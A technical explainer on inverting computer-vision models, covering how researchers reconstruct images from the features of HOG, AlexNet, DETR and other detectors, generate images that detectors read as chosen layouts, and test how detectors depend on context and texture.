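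$$\hat g(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[x \mid \Phi(x) = \phi\right].$$

Dosovitskiy and Brox treat this as an advantage. Sharp details in the average are those the network can infer confidently from the features, and the amount of blur indicates how much the features leave undetermined.

But "infer" here also includes predicting information that the features don't contain. When they inverted HOG, dark regions came out dark, although HOG's rescaling removes absolute brightness. A small constant in the rescaling could preserve some brightness information, so they multiplied the brightness of the input by 10 and by 0.1, and the reconstruction hardly changed. The network must have predicted the brightness from the pattern of edges and from what such scenes usually look like, much as HOGgles predicted the colour of grass.

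Averaging also does well on pixel error, the measure it optimizes. On a scale where 1 is the typical distance between two test photographs, the error for reconstructions from HOG was 0.24 with the inverse network, 0.61 with HOGgles and 0.63 with the search.

### Colour and position survive in AlexNet

Images reconstructed from AlexNet's convolutional layers look much like the original photographs, but with less fine detail at each successive layer. The reconstruction error roughly doubles between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, but the colours and the rough positions of large objects survive to the final layer. This surprised the two researchers, since classifying an image does not obviously require knowing where its objects are.

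Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had produced sharper images but lost the colours and positions. The two results are compatible because a search stops at any image whose features are close enough to the target, so a property that only slightly affects the features can take almost any value. A trained inverse network can learn to recover the property from that slight effect. The search images were therefore poor evidence that AlexNet had discarded colour.

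Dosovitskiy and Brox examined colour more closely with a photograph of a red apple and copies recoloured green and blue. They could reconstruct the colour from AlexNet's 1,000 final class scores. Setting the five largest scores to zero did little damage to the reconstruction, so most of the information was in the small scores of classes that AlexNet did not predict. A detector's low scores could carry similar information about the scene.

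They also checked whether the blur came from AlexNet or from the inverse network by training the two together, so that AlexNet's weights could change to help reconstruction. Reconstructions from the last convolutional layer were then almost perfect. The layer is therefore large enough to preserve most of a photograph, and the inverse network is good enough to recover it. The ordinary AlexNet loses detail mainly because it is trained to classify.

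### One inverse module for each part of DETR

This method needs a new inverse network for every layer examined, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2026) reduced that computation and applied the method to DETR in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*. They first posted the work in 2024 and published a revised version in a journal in September 2026.

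DETR has four parts that run one after another. For the street photograph, with the usual width of 256 numbers per vector in the transformer, the data shrink as follows:

| Stage | Arrangement | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 640 × 480 pixels, 3 colours | 921,600 |
| Backbone output | 20 × 15 positions, 2,048 channels | 614,400 |
| Encoder output | 20 × 15 positions, 256 channels | 76,800 |
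| Decoder output | 100 slots, 256 numbers each | 25,600 |
| Prediction head output | 100 slots, class scores and a box each | under 10,000 |

Write $f_1$ to $f_4$ for the backbone, encoder, decoder and prediction head, $h_0 = x$ for the photograph, and $h_k = f_k(h_{k-1})$ for the output of part $k$. An inverse module $g_k$ learns to recover the input of one part from its output:

$$\min_{g_k} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \lVert h_{k-1} - g_k(h_k) \rVert^2.$$

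Only the inverse backbone $g_1$ has to produce pixels. To see what the decoder retains, the program applies three modules in sequence,

$$\hat{x} = g_1(g_2(g_3(h_3))).$$

The alternative, called end-to-end inversion, is to train a separate network for each stage that goes all the way back to the image. Each of the four networks then has to learn the step from backbone features to pixels, while the modular version learns that step once and uses it for all four stages. The modular version needs 96 million parameters, compared with 358 million for end-to-end inversion.

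### Sharper pictures with larger errors

Rathjens and colleagues found that each method did better on one of two measures. For the decoder, the mean squared pixel error was 0.0641 with end-to-end inversion and 0.0937 with the modular chain. On Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better, the modular pictures scored 156.1 and the end-to-end pictures 309.5.

FID measures how realistic a set of pictures is. A program passes the reconstructions and a set of real photographs through an image classifier and records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the classifier's features for each set. It then computes

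$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

FID compares the reconstructions and the original photographs as two sets, not pair by pair, so shuffling the reconstructions would leave it unchanged. A low FID is therefore evidence that the reconstructions look realistic, but they may still misrepresent the photographs they were made from.

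The lower pixel error of end-to-end inversion also agrees with theory. For given features, the average image has the lowest possible squared error, and end-to-end training optimizes for that image directly. The modular chain is instead trained to predict average features, and the image it reconstructs from them may not be the average image.

Suppose one backbone feature is +1 for a red bus and −1 for a blue one, and the decoder's output again implies a 90% chance that the bus is red. The inverse modules before the last would return the average, $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The inverse backbone was trained only on +1 and −1, and it may well have learned to draw a red bus for any value clearly above zero. In that case, the chain outputs pure red. Its expected error is 0.20 instead of 0.18, but its picture looks like a real bus.

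This behaviour would explain both results but make the modular pictures harder to interpret. If the decoder's output implied a 60% chance that the bus was red, the feature average would be 0.2, and the chain might still draw a pure red bus. End-to-end inversion would return a purple one, and a viewer could see that the decoder's output did not determine the colour. Real inverse modules are more complicated than this example, but a sharp modular picture is weaker evidence of certainty than a sharp end-to-end one.

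### DETR misses most objects in its own reconstructions

Rathjens and colleagues also ran DETR on the reconstructed images. It reached an average precision of 0.05 on images reconstructed from its own backbone features. Carion and colleagues report 0.42 for DETR with the standard ResNet-50 backbone on the original COCO photographs.

The backbone features must contain the information DETR needs to reach the higher score of 0.42, because DETR computes all its boxes and labels from them alone. Most of that information is lost afterwards, when the inverse backbone reconstructs the picture or when DETR processes that picture.

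People may still recognize objects in the pictures despite the low score. Average precision on COCO rewards tightly fitting boxes, and DETR was trained on sharp photographs, so blur may affect DETR more than a human viewer. But the low score means we cannot conclude that the backbone failed to encode a small object just because the object is missing from a backbone reconstruction. The same limit applies to the later stages, since every modular reconstruction passes through the same inverse backbone.

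### Typical colours, typical shapes and a suit around a tie

Reconstructions from later stages differ consistently from the original images. When Rathjens and colleagues gave an object an unusual colour, the reconstruction shifted towards a colour typical of its class. Shapes also became more typical. Objects that DETR had failed to detect disappeared, and in one reconstruction a suit appeared around a tie.

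These changes are what one would expect if DETR replaced an object's details with something closer to its class as the features passed through the network. DETR is trained to output only a label and a box, so it does not need to keep details such as a bus's colour once it has identified the bus.

The inverse modules could produce the same changes. In the bus example, the blue bus comes out red whichever method we use, because red is more common in the training photographs. We still learn something about DETR from this, because a well-trained inverse network would have used the blue if the features had recorded it clearly. But each additional module can push a weak trace of blue closer to the typical colour. To separate the two effects, one can compare the modular and end-to-end pictures from the same stage. A colour shift that appears in both is more likely to reflect what the features lack.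 One could also train a small network to predict the colour directly from the features. If it succeeds where the picture shows the typical colour, the chain of inverse modules has lost the information.

Another possible reason the objects vanish is that they are small. An object 32 pixels square covers only 0.3% of the street photograph, so a mistake there adds little to a squared error over the whole image. DETR also misses small objects most often. Carion and colleagues report an average precision of 0.205 for small objects and 0.611 for large ones. An inverse network could therefore omit the same objects that the detector misses, even if its omissions were unconnected to the detector's misses. The finding would be much more convincing if undetected objects vanished more often than detected objects of the same size and class.

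The suit is the clearest example of an addition. COCO has a class for ties but none for suits, so DETR was not trained to detect suits. Its features may still contain information about what surrounded the tie, because the encoder mixes information across the image. But even if the features encode only the presence of a tie, the inverse network will also draw a suit, because most ties in photographs are worn with one. When researchers synthesize images from a detector's outputs, objects also appear with things that usually accompany them.

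### The recolouring test and the Vision Transformer

Rathjens and colleagues also tested the role of colour without relying on the reconstructions. They recoloured objects in photographs and measured how well DETR and the Vision Transformer (ViT) then performed. ViT is an image classifier that cuts a photograph into square patches and processes them with a transformer. Recolouring lowered ViT's accuracy but not DETR's.

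This is evidence that colour matters little to DETR's output. DETR's features may still encode colour, because a detector can encode a property and then give it little weight. The reconstructions provide evidence about what the features retain, while the accuracy test provides evidence about what the detector uses. The two results agree, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

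Training for detection rather than classification may not be what makes DETR less sensitive to colour than the Vision Transformer, because the two models also differ in architecture and training data. DETR begins with a convolutional backbone, while the Vision Transformer applies its transformer directly to image patches. Their tasks also differ in difficulty. A classifier may have to separate two similar bird species by plumage, whereas COCO has a single class for all birds.

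A study of classifiers gives a specific reason to suspect the backbone. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used an image generator to invert the last feature map of three networks. Pictures from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and SwinV2, a modern transformer, closely matched the originals in colour and texture. Pictures from ResNet-50, which was trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, usually had the right content in the right places but much less accurate colours. Neukirch and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the networks' features.

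DETR's standard backbone is also a ResNet-50. Carion and colleagues initialized it with ImageNet weights from the torchvision library, and Neukirch and colleagues took their ResNet-50 weights from the same library. Some of the colour loss in DETR may therefore have been present before detection training. The contrast between ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 shows that the convolutional design alone can't be the cause. Both modern networks were also trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

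A cleaner experiment would invert the same ResNet-50 before and after detection training, using identical inverse networks trained on the same photographs. If the reconstructed colours were less accurate only after detection training, that training would be the likely cause. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* takes a similar approach to models other than detectors, training one type of reconstructor on the features of several image encoders and ranking the encoders by how much of the image it recovers. Encoders with more image-centred training goals or a finer grid ranked higher. In the same study, rotating the feature vectors changed the colours of the reconstruction predictably, so those features represented colour fairly simply.

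### Where objects are, and what changes from layer to layer

Position is easy to recover from DETR's backbone and encoder because both keep one vector for each position in the grid. If a vector at the left of the grid changes, the inverse module should change the left of the image. This correspondence is less exact in the encoder, which mixes information between positions. Carion and colleagues plotted the encoder's attention weights, which measure how much each position draws on every other, for a few chosen points. The attention from a point on one animal was mostly on that animal and much less on its neighbour. The encoder therefore seems to separate objects before the decoder classifies them.

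The decoder outputs 100 slot vectors instead of a grid, so an inverse decoder has to reconstruct a map of the scene from a list of objects. It has to recover position from the values in these vectors, which the prediction head uses to compute the boxes. The slot number also helps, because each slot specializes in certain areas and box sizes, although almost all of them sometimes predict a box as large as the whole image. In the street photograph, the inverse decoder has good information for placing the car and the woman, but much less for the wall behind them, which belongs to no detected object.

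The decoder's attention also suggests how texture and colour might get lost. It falls mostly on an object's extremities, such as heads and legs, and Carion and colleagues suggest that these are enough to determine the class and the edges of the box. The surface in between would then contribute less. This is only indirect evidence, since the encoder has already mixed information from the whole object into the vectors at its extremities.

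DETR's six decoder layers refine one set of predictions. During training, DETR applies the same prediction head to every layer's output, so all six outputs must have roughly the same format. An inverse decoder trained on the last layer may therefore produce usable images from earlier ones. Those images would need careful interpretation because the early predictions are worse. Average precision rises by 8.2 points from the first layer to the last, and the first layer often detects the same object several times. Carion and colleagues found that removing duplicates with NMS improved the first layer's output but slightly harmed the last layer's.

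Researchers have also inverted intermediate layers of other detectors, mostly to find out whether features leak private information. *UpCycling* (2022) proposes that vehicles share features from 3D object detectors instead of the raw point clouds measured by their laser scanners. It trains decoders to recover the point cloud from the first, third and fifth layers of two detectors' backbones, and finds that recovery gets harder with depth. It concludes that accurate recovery from the last layer is impossible, but the failure of one kind of decoder doesn't prove this, just as a blurred reconstruction doesn't prove that DETR has lost a detail.

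*Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection* (2024) tests a similar risk for YOLOv5m, a single-stage detector. A small device computes the first layers and sends the features elsewhere for the remaining computation. The proposed system compresses the features to make them harder for an attacker to invert while keeping the detector accurate. The researchers checked whether software could still recognize faces and read number plates in the attacker's reconstructions. Recognition tests like these are more useful than average pixel error when a few small regions matter most, and they would also suit small objects in DETR's reconstructions.

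### Sampling one image instead of averaging many

A reconstruction need not average all the possible images. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), also by Dosovitskiy and Brox, attributes the over-smoothed results of their earlier inverse networks to this averaging. The newer version adds a second network that learns to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, and trains the inverse network to produce reconstructions that the second network classifies as real. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) instead describes a model that learns a probability distribution over images, from which one can draw samples. For the bus, an ideal sampler would return a red bus in nine pictures out of ten and a blue one in the tenth.

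*FeatInv* generates images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Neukirch and colleagues took a model that could already produce realistic images and froze its weights. They trained an added network that takes a feature map as input and adjusts the model's steps to match it. Training took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors for each classifier. Runs with different noise give different images.

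The images are far more realistic than those from DETR, with FID scores between 7 and 12, although the scores are only roughly comparable because the datasets differ. But the images are less faithful than they look. When ResNet-50 classified images made from its own features, its top prediction matched the original prediction in only 63% of cases, and the original prediction was among its top five in 87%. For SwinV2, the figures were 81% and 95%.

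The spatial arrangement of the features matters. Neukirch and colleagues also averaged each feature map over all its positions before giving it to the generator, and ResNet-50's top prediction then matched in only 22% of cases. The resulting images often still showed the right kind of object, but the composition was wrong.

The researchers then had each network classify pictures made from the other networks' features. SwinV2's first choice on the ResNet-50 pictures matched its original prediction in 65% of cases, slightly more often than ResNet-50's own first choice did. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also means that the pictures contain content that any good classifier recognizes, not just the network that supplied the features. Some of that content must come from the generator, which had learned to produce natural images before it saw any of these features.

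*FeatInv* tests its method only on classifiers. The method accepts any feature map, so it should work on DETR's backbone and encoder with little change, but the decoder's slots would have to be fed to the generator differently. It would produce several sharp images instead of one blurred average, perhaps with a red bus in one sample and a blue bus in the next. As with HOGgles' dictionary, a detail that every sample shares could still come from the generator rather than from DETR's features.

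## Generating images that a detector reads as a chosen scene

DETR missed most objects in the pictures that Rathjens and colleagues reconstructed from its own features. Layout inversion instead makes recognition by the detector the goal. An experimenter chooses objects and their boxes, and a program searches for an image in which the detector detects exactly those objects in those boxes. Cao and Johnson developed the method to find out which visual cues detectors had learned. The search starts from noise and uses neither a photograph nor its features, so everything in the result comes from the layout, the detector, the image prior or the random start.

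### Getting a gradient past the filtering step

For the street photograph, the layout would be a car, a person and a bicycle, each with a box. Gradient descent can't adjust the pixels to bring the detector's final list closer to this layout, because NMS and the score threshold leave no gradient to follow. For example, if the detector reports only candidates that score above 0.5, raising a car score from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the list.

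Cao and Johnson therefore treat the detector as two parts. The neural network computes raw outputs $\Phi(x)$, the class scores and box of every candidate in the image $x$, and these change smoothly with the pixels. A filter $f$, which consists of the score threshold and NMS, turns them into the final list. The method adds a set of pseudo-targets $Z$, which are made-up raw outputs that the filter would turn into the chosen layout $\hat L$. It then solves

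$$\min_{x,\,Z} \; \ell(f(Z), \hat L) + \lambda\, d(Z, \Phi(x)) + R(x).$$

The first term is zero if the filter turns $Z$ into exactly the chosen layout, and infinite otherwise. The second term measures the distance between the pseudo-targets and the network's real outputs. $R$ is the image prior.

The program alternates between two steps. It first holds the image fixed and sets $Z$ to the values closest to the current raw outputs that would produce the layout. It then holds $Z$ fixed and takes one gradient step on the pixels to move the real outputs towards $Z$. The gradient passes only through the network and the prior, not the filter. The search stops after 1,000 rounds.

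Finding the smallest change exactly would be difficult, so the program uses a simple rule. For each object in the layout, the candidate whose box overlaps the object most gets the object's class and box as its target. Any other candidate that would survive the filter gets the target "background". The rest keep their own outputs as targets.

Take a layout with a single car, in a box 192 pixels wide and 128 high. Partway through the search, the raw outputs might include these three candidates, with a limit of 0.5 for both the score and the overlap in NMS:

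| Candidate | Position of its box | Current score | Pseudo-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 pixels right of the target, IoU 0.78 | car, 0.30 | car, with the target box |
| B | elsewhere in the image, IoU 0 | dog, 0.80 | background |
| C | 48 pixels left of the target, IoU 0.60 | car, 0.10 | its own output |

At this point the detector would report one dog and no car. The next gradient step changes the pixels to raise A's car score, move A's box left, and lower B's dog score. C needs no correction because its score is too low to pass the filter.

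Many rounds later, A might have a car score of 0.90 and sit exactly on the target. B has dropped to 0.40. C has risen to 0.60 because three quarters of its box covers the same pixels as A's. C now passes the score threshold, but NMS deletes it because its IoU with A is 0.60, so the rule still doesn't push its score down. Doing so would have interfered with raising A's score, since the two boxes share most of their pixels.

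The distance $d$ combines two losses that are common in detector training. One is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target class. In the table it is $-\ln 0.30 = 1.20$ for A and, if the remaining 0.20 is the probability of background, 1.61 for B. The other is the generalized IoU loss for boxes,

$$\ell_{reg} = 1 - \left( \mathrm{IoU} - \frac{\text{area of } E \text{ outside both boxes}}{\text{area of } E} \right),$$

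where $E$ is the smallest rectangle around both boxes. A and the target fill their rectangle completely, so the loss is $1 - 0.78 = 0.22$. The extra term matters when two boxes don't touch. Their IoU is then zero at any distance, but the fraction shrinks as they approach, which gives the search a slope to follow.

The mild image prior combines the total-variation penalty, a penalty on large pixel values and a periodic blur. These favour smooth images. Unlike the dictionary in HOGgles or the image generator in *FeatInv*, they contain no information about wheels or faces, so any wheel that appears must come from the detector.

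Faster R-CNN filters its candidates twice, once after the region proposal network and again after the second network. Cao and Johnson use a separate set of pseudo-targets for each stage and alternate between updating the image and updating both sets. They also add a loss that improves the proposals, because the second network can classify only the regions that the first one passes on.

### Four detectors and the same layouts

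Cao and Johnson inverted layouts from the COCO validation photographs with four detectors: RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and FCOS. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN with a head that predicts which pixels belong to each object. FCOS is a single-stage detector that predicts boxes directly from grid positions, without anchors. All four were trained on COCO and used a ResNet-50 backbone with a feature pyramid, which provides feature grids at several resolutions for objects of different sizes.

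The layouts contained only class names and boxes (and outlines for Mask R-CNN), but the pictures also show people with faces, shirts, trousers and shoes, and cars with wheels, windows and lights. People's postures also differ depending on whether they are under an umbrella, on a horse or beside a table. The boxes may partly explain this, since a rider and a person standing under an umbrella have boxes of different shapes.

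The two-stage detectors produced clear outlines and internal parts, such as a horse's ear, eye and hoof. The single-stage detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, also produced clear small objects, but their large objects were often a jumble of parts. Cao and Johnson suspect that single-stage detectors have trouble representing the overall structure of large objects. In a two-stage detector, RoIAlign resamples the features of each proposed region to a fixed size, which may make it easier for the second network to use the whole object.

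They then checked whether one detector recognizes the pictures made with another. They inverted 1,000 COCO layouts with each detector, ran all the detectors on all the pictures, and computed AP on a scale from 0 to 100. The table's rows show which detector was used to make the pictures, and its columns show which detector was tested on them.

| Pictures made with | RetinaNet | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN, boxes | Mask R-CNN, masks |
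|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 91.6 | 61.0 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 17.5 |
| FCOS | 56.2 | 95.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 16.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.6 | 75.1 | 94.8 | 86.1 | 25.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, boxes only | 69.4 | 69.3 | 86.3 | 94.3 | 26.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, boxes and masks | 63.1 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 93.6 | 85.1 |

A detector doesn't reach an AP of 100 even on images generated using it. The strictest AP threshold requires an IoU of 0.95, so the box for a small object must be accurate almost to the pixel, and the blur in the generated images makes this harder.

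The transfer scores show that the pictures contain patterns that all four detectors had learned to recognize. The lowest box score in the table is 52.7, whereas noise that raised the score on only one network would have scored close to zero on the others. The shared patterns are not necessarily realistic, though. Every box score in the table is higher than the 42 that DETR reaches on real COCO photographs. Photographs contain objects that are half hidden or badly lit, but the search makes every object as recognizable as it can, so the pictures are probably closer to caricatures than to typical photographs.

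Cao and Johnson also read the table as a measure of similarity between detectors. They conclude that Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN rely on similar cues because each recognizes the other's pictures well. This is plausible, since the two designs are nearly the same. But the table is not symmetric. RetinaNet scores 74.6 on pictures from Faster R-CNN, which scores only 59.4 on pictures from RetinaNet. FCOS, a single-stage detector like RetinaNet, also does better on Faster R-CNN's pictures (75.1) than on RetinaNet's (61.0). A score must therefore depend on how good the pictures are as well as on how similar the detectors are. Faster R-CNN's pictures may contain clearer objects.

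Images that look clearer to people don't necessarily transfer better, though. Cao and Johnson judged the FCOS images finer than RetinaNet's, but Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN both scored slightly lower on the FCOS images.

### Training a second detector on the pictures

The four detectors were trained on the same photographs, so a pattern could transfer between them and still look unlike anything in those photographs. Training a new network on synthesized images alone and testing it on real ones can measure the difference.

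In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) synthesized images from a classifier that was 95.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and used them to train a second network to imitate the first. The second network was 13.6% accurate on real photographs when the images were synthesized without an image prior, and 30.0% accurate when the synthesis penalized total variation and large pixel values. Guessing gives 10%. Yet the original network assigned the intended class to the examples of both kinds that the paper shows. A network can thus classify an image as intended even though the image lacks most of what another network needs to learn about real photographs.

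Yin and colleagues got much better results by adding a prior from inside the network. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each channel and store its average mean and variance from training. The extra penalty compares a batch of synthesized images with these stored values,

$$R_{BN}(x) = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(x) - \mu_l^{BN} \rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2(x) - \sigma_l^{2\,BN} \rVert,$$

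where $l$ runs over the layers. With this penalty, the second network reached 91.4%. Cao and Johnson used only simple smoothness priors, so their pictures may also differ from photographs in ways that the transfer test doesn't reveal.

*Data-free Knowledge Distillation for Object Detection* (Chawla, Yin and colleagues, 2021) adapts the batch-normalization prior to detectors. It aims to let people train a new detector from an existing one when they don't have the original training images, for example because a company may share its detector but not its private photographs. The method, DIODE, inverts YOLOv3 using the loss that YOLOv3 was trained with. This loss compares the raw outputs with the chosen boxes, so DIODE needs neither NMS nor pseudo-targets.

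A separate detector, a smaller YOLOv3 also trained on COCO, was used to check the pictures. Its AP (at an IoU threshold of 0.5) was 0.49 on the first version of the pictures. It rose to 0.71 when the program randomly flipped, shifted, brightened and partly covered the pictures during the search. Covering random patches alone raised it to 0.70, probably because an object then has to be recognizable from several of its parts.

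The main experiment trained new copies of YOLOv3 to imitate the raw outputs of the original, which had an AP of 0.608 on real COCO photographs. The new detectors differed only in the images they learned from:

| Training images | AP on real COCO photographs |
|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 0.524 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.466 |
| DIODE, with extra objects that appeared during the search | 0.450 |
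| PASCAL VOC photographs | 0.443 |
| DIODE, several pictures tiled into one | 0.435 |
| DIODE, one requested object per picture | 0.418 |
| Photographs from driving videos | 0.313 |
| Scenes from a video game | 0.285 |

Synthesized pictures worked about as well for training a new detector as photographs of similar everyday objects, and much better than real street scenes. This is good evidence that a detector's weights contain a lot of usable information about what its training photographs looked like. It is weaker evidence that the pictures are realistic, because the new detector learned from the original's outputs. A picture was useful if the original produced informative outputs for it, even if it didn't look like a real photograph.

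Later work extended the approach to other detectors and uses. *Beyond Classification* (2021) also trains a new detector without access to the original data, and applies the idea to Faster R-CNN. *Task-Specific Zero-shot Quantization-Aware Training for Object Detection* (2025) synthesizes images for retraining detectors that lose accuracy when their weights are stored at low precision. It starts with one random object and uses the detector's predictions to add more classes and boxes.

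### Separate pictures for class, box and outline

Mask R-CNN's second network has three heads, which predict an object's class, box and outline. Cao and Johnson repeated the inversion with different combinations of these heads and ignored the outputs of the others.

Images generated using only the class head contained parts and textures but no coherent body, much like images generated from classifiers. The box head produced roughly shaped blobs in the right places, such as a bird's body and beak. The mask head produced clean outlines but no eyes or feathers. They concluded that the class head relies more on distinctive details such as texture, and the box head on structure and boundaries. Attribution on real photographs was consistent with this. Heads and fur mattered most for the class, and edges and corners for the box.

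The box head produces something like a bird, which is slightly surprising because a box is only four numbers. A likely reason is that the second network usually predicts a separate box correction for each class, so its features have to reflect the object's class. The missing body in the class-only pictures is as hard to interpret as the scattered pieces of bell pepper in pictures made from classifiers, because the class head might also respond to the whole body, and scattered feathers might just be easier for the search to produce.

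Cao and Johnson suggest that the two heads should share less computation than they do in many detectors. As support, they point to newer designs that separate the heads.

### Surfboards that nobody requested

To match a full layout, the detector must treat everything outside the chosen boxes as background. Cao and Johnson removed this condition to see what else would appear. They applied activation maximization to a single output, choosing one anchor in RetinaNet or Faster R-CNN and maximizing its score for one class without constraining any other candidate.

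The generated images contained the requested object and often others. Broccoli appeared next to carrots, beds and couches below cats and dogs, and potted plants near couches. To count these additions, the researchers generated 1,000 images for each class, with the same anchor but different random starts, and ran the detector on them again. They recorded every other class it detected with confidence above 0.5.

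Surfboards were the most striking addition for people, appearing near most of them. Surfboards and boats were usually below the person, and birds and umbrellas were usually above. Birds also tended to be on the right, which Cao and Johnson suggest may reflect how people compose photographs. Beds rarely appeared near people, even though people appeared near more than 20% of beds.

Unequal class sizes could explain the bed result. If 5,000 photographs contain people, 400 contain a bed and 200 contain both, then half of the photographs with beds include a person, but only 4% of those with people include a bed. The surfboard count is harder to explain this way, because few of COCO's photographs of people include a surfboard. The counts therefore show which additions raise the score most during the search, not how often objects occur together.

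These pictures are fairly good evidence that surroundings affect the class score. The search started from noise and rewarded only one anchor's score, and the priors favour only smooth images, so a surfboard probably appeared because it raised that score. The object counts are less reliable, because the same detector shaped the pictures and labelled the objects in them. A patch of green texture that raises the carrot score might also trigger the label "broccoli" without looking like broccoli to any other network. The transfer test doesn't settle this, because it used pictures of full layouts. Running a different detector on the single-anchor pictures would be a simple check.

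Chawla and colleagues saw similar additions with YOLOv3. Trains appeared on tracks, and a picture of a microwave also contained a cup and a bowl. In their case, the batch-normalization prior may have caused the additions, since it makes the whole picture match the average statistics of photographs. But the new detector scored 0.450 on real photographs when trained with these extra objects as targets, compared with 0.435 when trained on tiled pictures. If the extra objects were only mislabelled texture, they probably would not have helped. However, the difference is small, and Chawla and colleagues report only one score for each.

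### Changing the background behind a real object

A more direct test is to keep a real object and replace its surroundings. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) did this in *ContextShift*. They took COCO photographs with a single labelled object and pasted the object onto photographs of other places that contained no detectable objects. They tested Faster R-CNN and four newer detectors: YOLO26M and three descendants of DETR (Deformable DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR).

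Misses rose for all five detectors, by 90% for Deformable DETR, 152% for D-FINE, 159% for YOLO26M, 184% for RF-DETR and 227% for Faster R-CNN. These percentages make the increases look larger than they are, because a detector probably misses few objects in photographs that contain only one. False alarms fell by 33% to 61%. An unfamiliar background therefore mainly made the detectors report fewer objects, and they seldom reported a wrong object in place of the right one.

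To find out which backgrounds did the most harm, Zlotnikov and colleagues measured how strongly an object class $o$ goes with a type of place $p$:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log P(o,p) - \log\left(P(o)P(p)\right)}{-\log P(o,p)}.$$

The value is positive if the object and scene occur together more often than chance, and negative if less often. For pizza it is 0.87 with a pizzeria, about zero with a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden. In the least familiar fifth of the combinations, the share of objects with any candidate box in roughly the right place fell by 22.5%. Where a candidate remained, its confidence fell by only 3.3% on average. Context seems to affect whether a detector proposes an object more than it affects the detector's confidence in the proposal.

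All five detectors did best when the object and the place occurred together about as often as chance would predict, not in the most typical places. The loss of candidates was 9.9% in the most familiar fifth, against 3.6% in the middle fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn quite specific patterns in familiar scenes, such as the usual lighting and scale, and that a pasted object breaks these patterns.

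A weaker version of the same pattern appeared in unmodified COCO photographs. Compared with the middle fifth, misses rose by 29% to 66% in the least typical places and by 8% to 23% in the most typical ones. Pasting therefore can't be the only cause. But the fifths probably contain different kinds of objects. A kitchen is a typical place for a knife, and knives are small and often partly hidden there, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to context.

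Putting a solid colour behind the objects increased misses by only 13% on average across the five detectors, and slightly reduced them for one. This test used photographs with any number of objects, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those above. Still, it suggests that detectors can usually recognize an object without familiar surroundings.

Cao and Johnson's general conclusion that detection depends on context thus holds for current detectors. Their specific claim, that detectors use particular companion objects, remains open because Zlotnikov and colleagues changed the type of place and removed all the companions at once. One could test whether a surfboard helps a detector recognize a person by erasing surfboards from photographs of surfers, filling the gap with sea, and measuring how far the score for "person" falls.

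*Don't let the information slip away* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that current YOLO and DETR models concentrate on foreground objects and neglect the background. It proposes a detector that uses the background more and reports better accuracy on COCO. This complaint is compatible with the previous one, though it sounds like the opposite, because a detector can use context inefficiently and still fail when the context changes. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, likewise reports that context improves detection but that detectors commonly have difficulty with objects outside their usual context.

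The dependence seems to come at least partly from the training photographs. When Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO model with about 11,000 additional images whose objects or backgrounds had been altered, it missed 9% to 21% fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the type of alteration.

### Five sizes and a painted object

Cao and Johnson also made single-anchor pictures for anchors of five sizes, from 32 to 512 pixels square. At the two smallest sizes, objects had a clear overall shape and plenty of context, such as a car on a road or a dog next to a person. At the middle size, dogs had faces and legs, cars had wheels and windows, and there was still some context. At the largest sizes, the pictures contained disconnected parts and texture, with little structure or context. Cao and Johnson inferred that detectors recognize small objects by shape and surroundings, and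 large ones by parts and texture.

The search itself could produce some of this difference. The blur and the total-variation penalty act on nearby pixels, so they can keep a car 32 pixels wide coherent but do little to connect the front and back of one 512 pixels wide. A large anchor also leaves less room in the picture for context.

Cao and Johnson therefore ran a test on real photographs that does not depend on the search. Style transfer repaints an image in the texture and colours of another, such as a painting. They used it to repaint each object in the COCO validation set within its outline, left the background unchanged, and compared the outputs of RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN before and after.

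Confidence fell for objects of every size, and most for large ones. The IoU with the true box hardly changed and even improved slightly. This supports the claims that detecting large objects depends more on texture and that texture matters more for the class than for the box. The experiment doesn't test whether the box head depends on the outline, because repainting inside the outline keeps it and may even sharpen it, as Cao and Johnson note. Faster R-CNN lost slightly less confidence than RetinaNet, which fits with large objects being clearer in Faster R-CNN's pictures.

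The evidence on small objects is less convincing. Small objects usually start with lower confidence, so they have less to lose. Style transfer may also damage them in ways that have nothing to do with texture. Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Trapped in texture bias?*, measured this damage. They tested 68 trained models, most of them instance-segmentation models, which outline objects as well as detecting them. The models included versions of Mask R-CNN and DETR. As a control, they ran the style-transfer program at zero strength, so that it processed the image without adding any new style. Each figure below is the share of a model's normal AP that remained, averaged over types of model:

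| What the program repainted | Object size | Zero strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | small | 19% | 4% |
| Whole image | large | 78% | 28% |
| Objects only | medium | 70% | 48% |
| Objects only | large | 87% | 56% |
| Background only | small | 63% | 63% |
| Background only | large | 96% | 101% |

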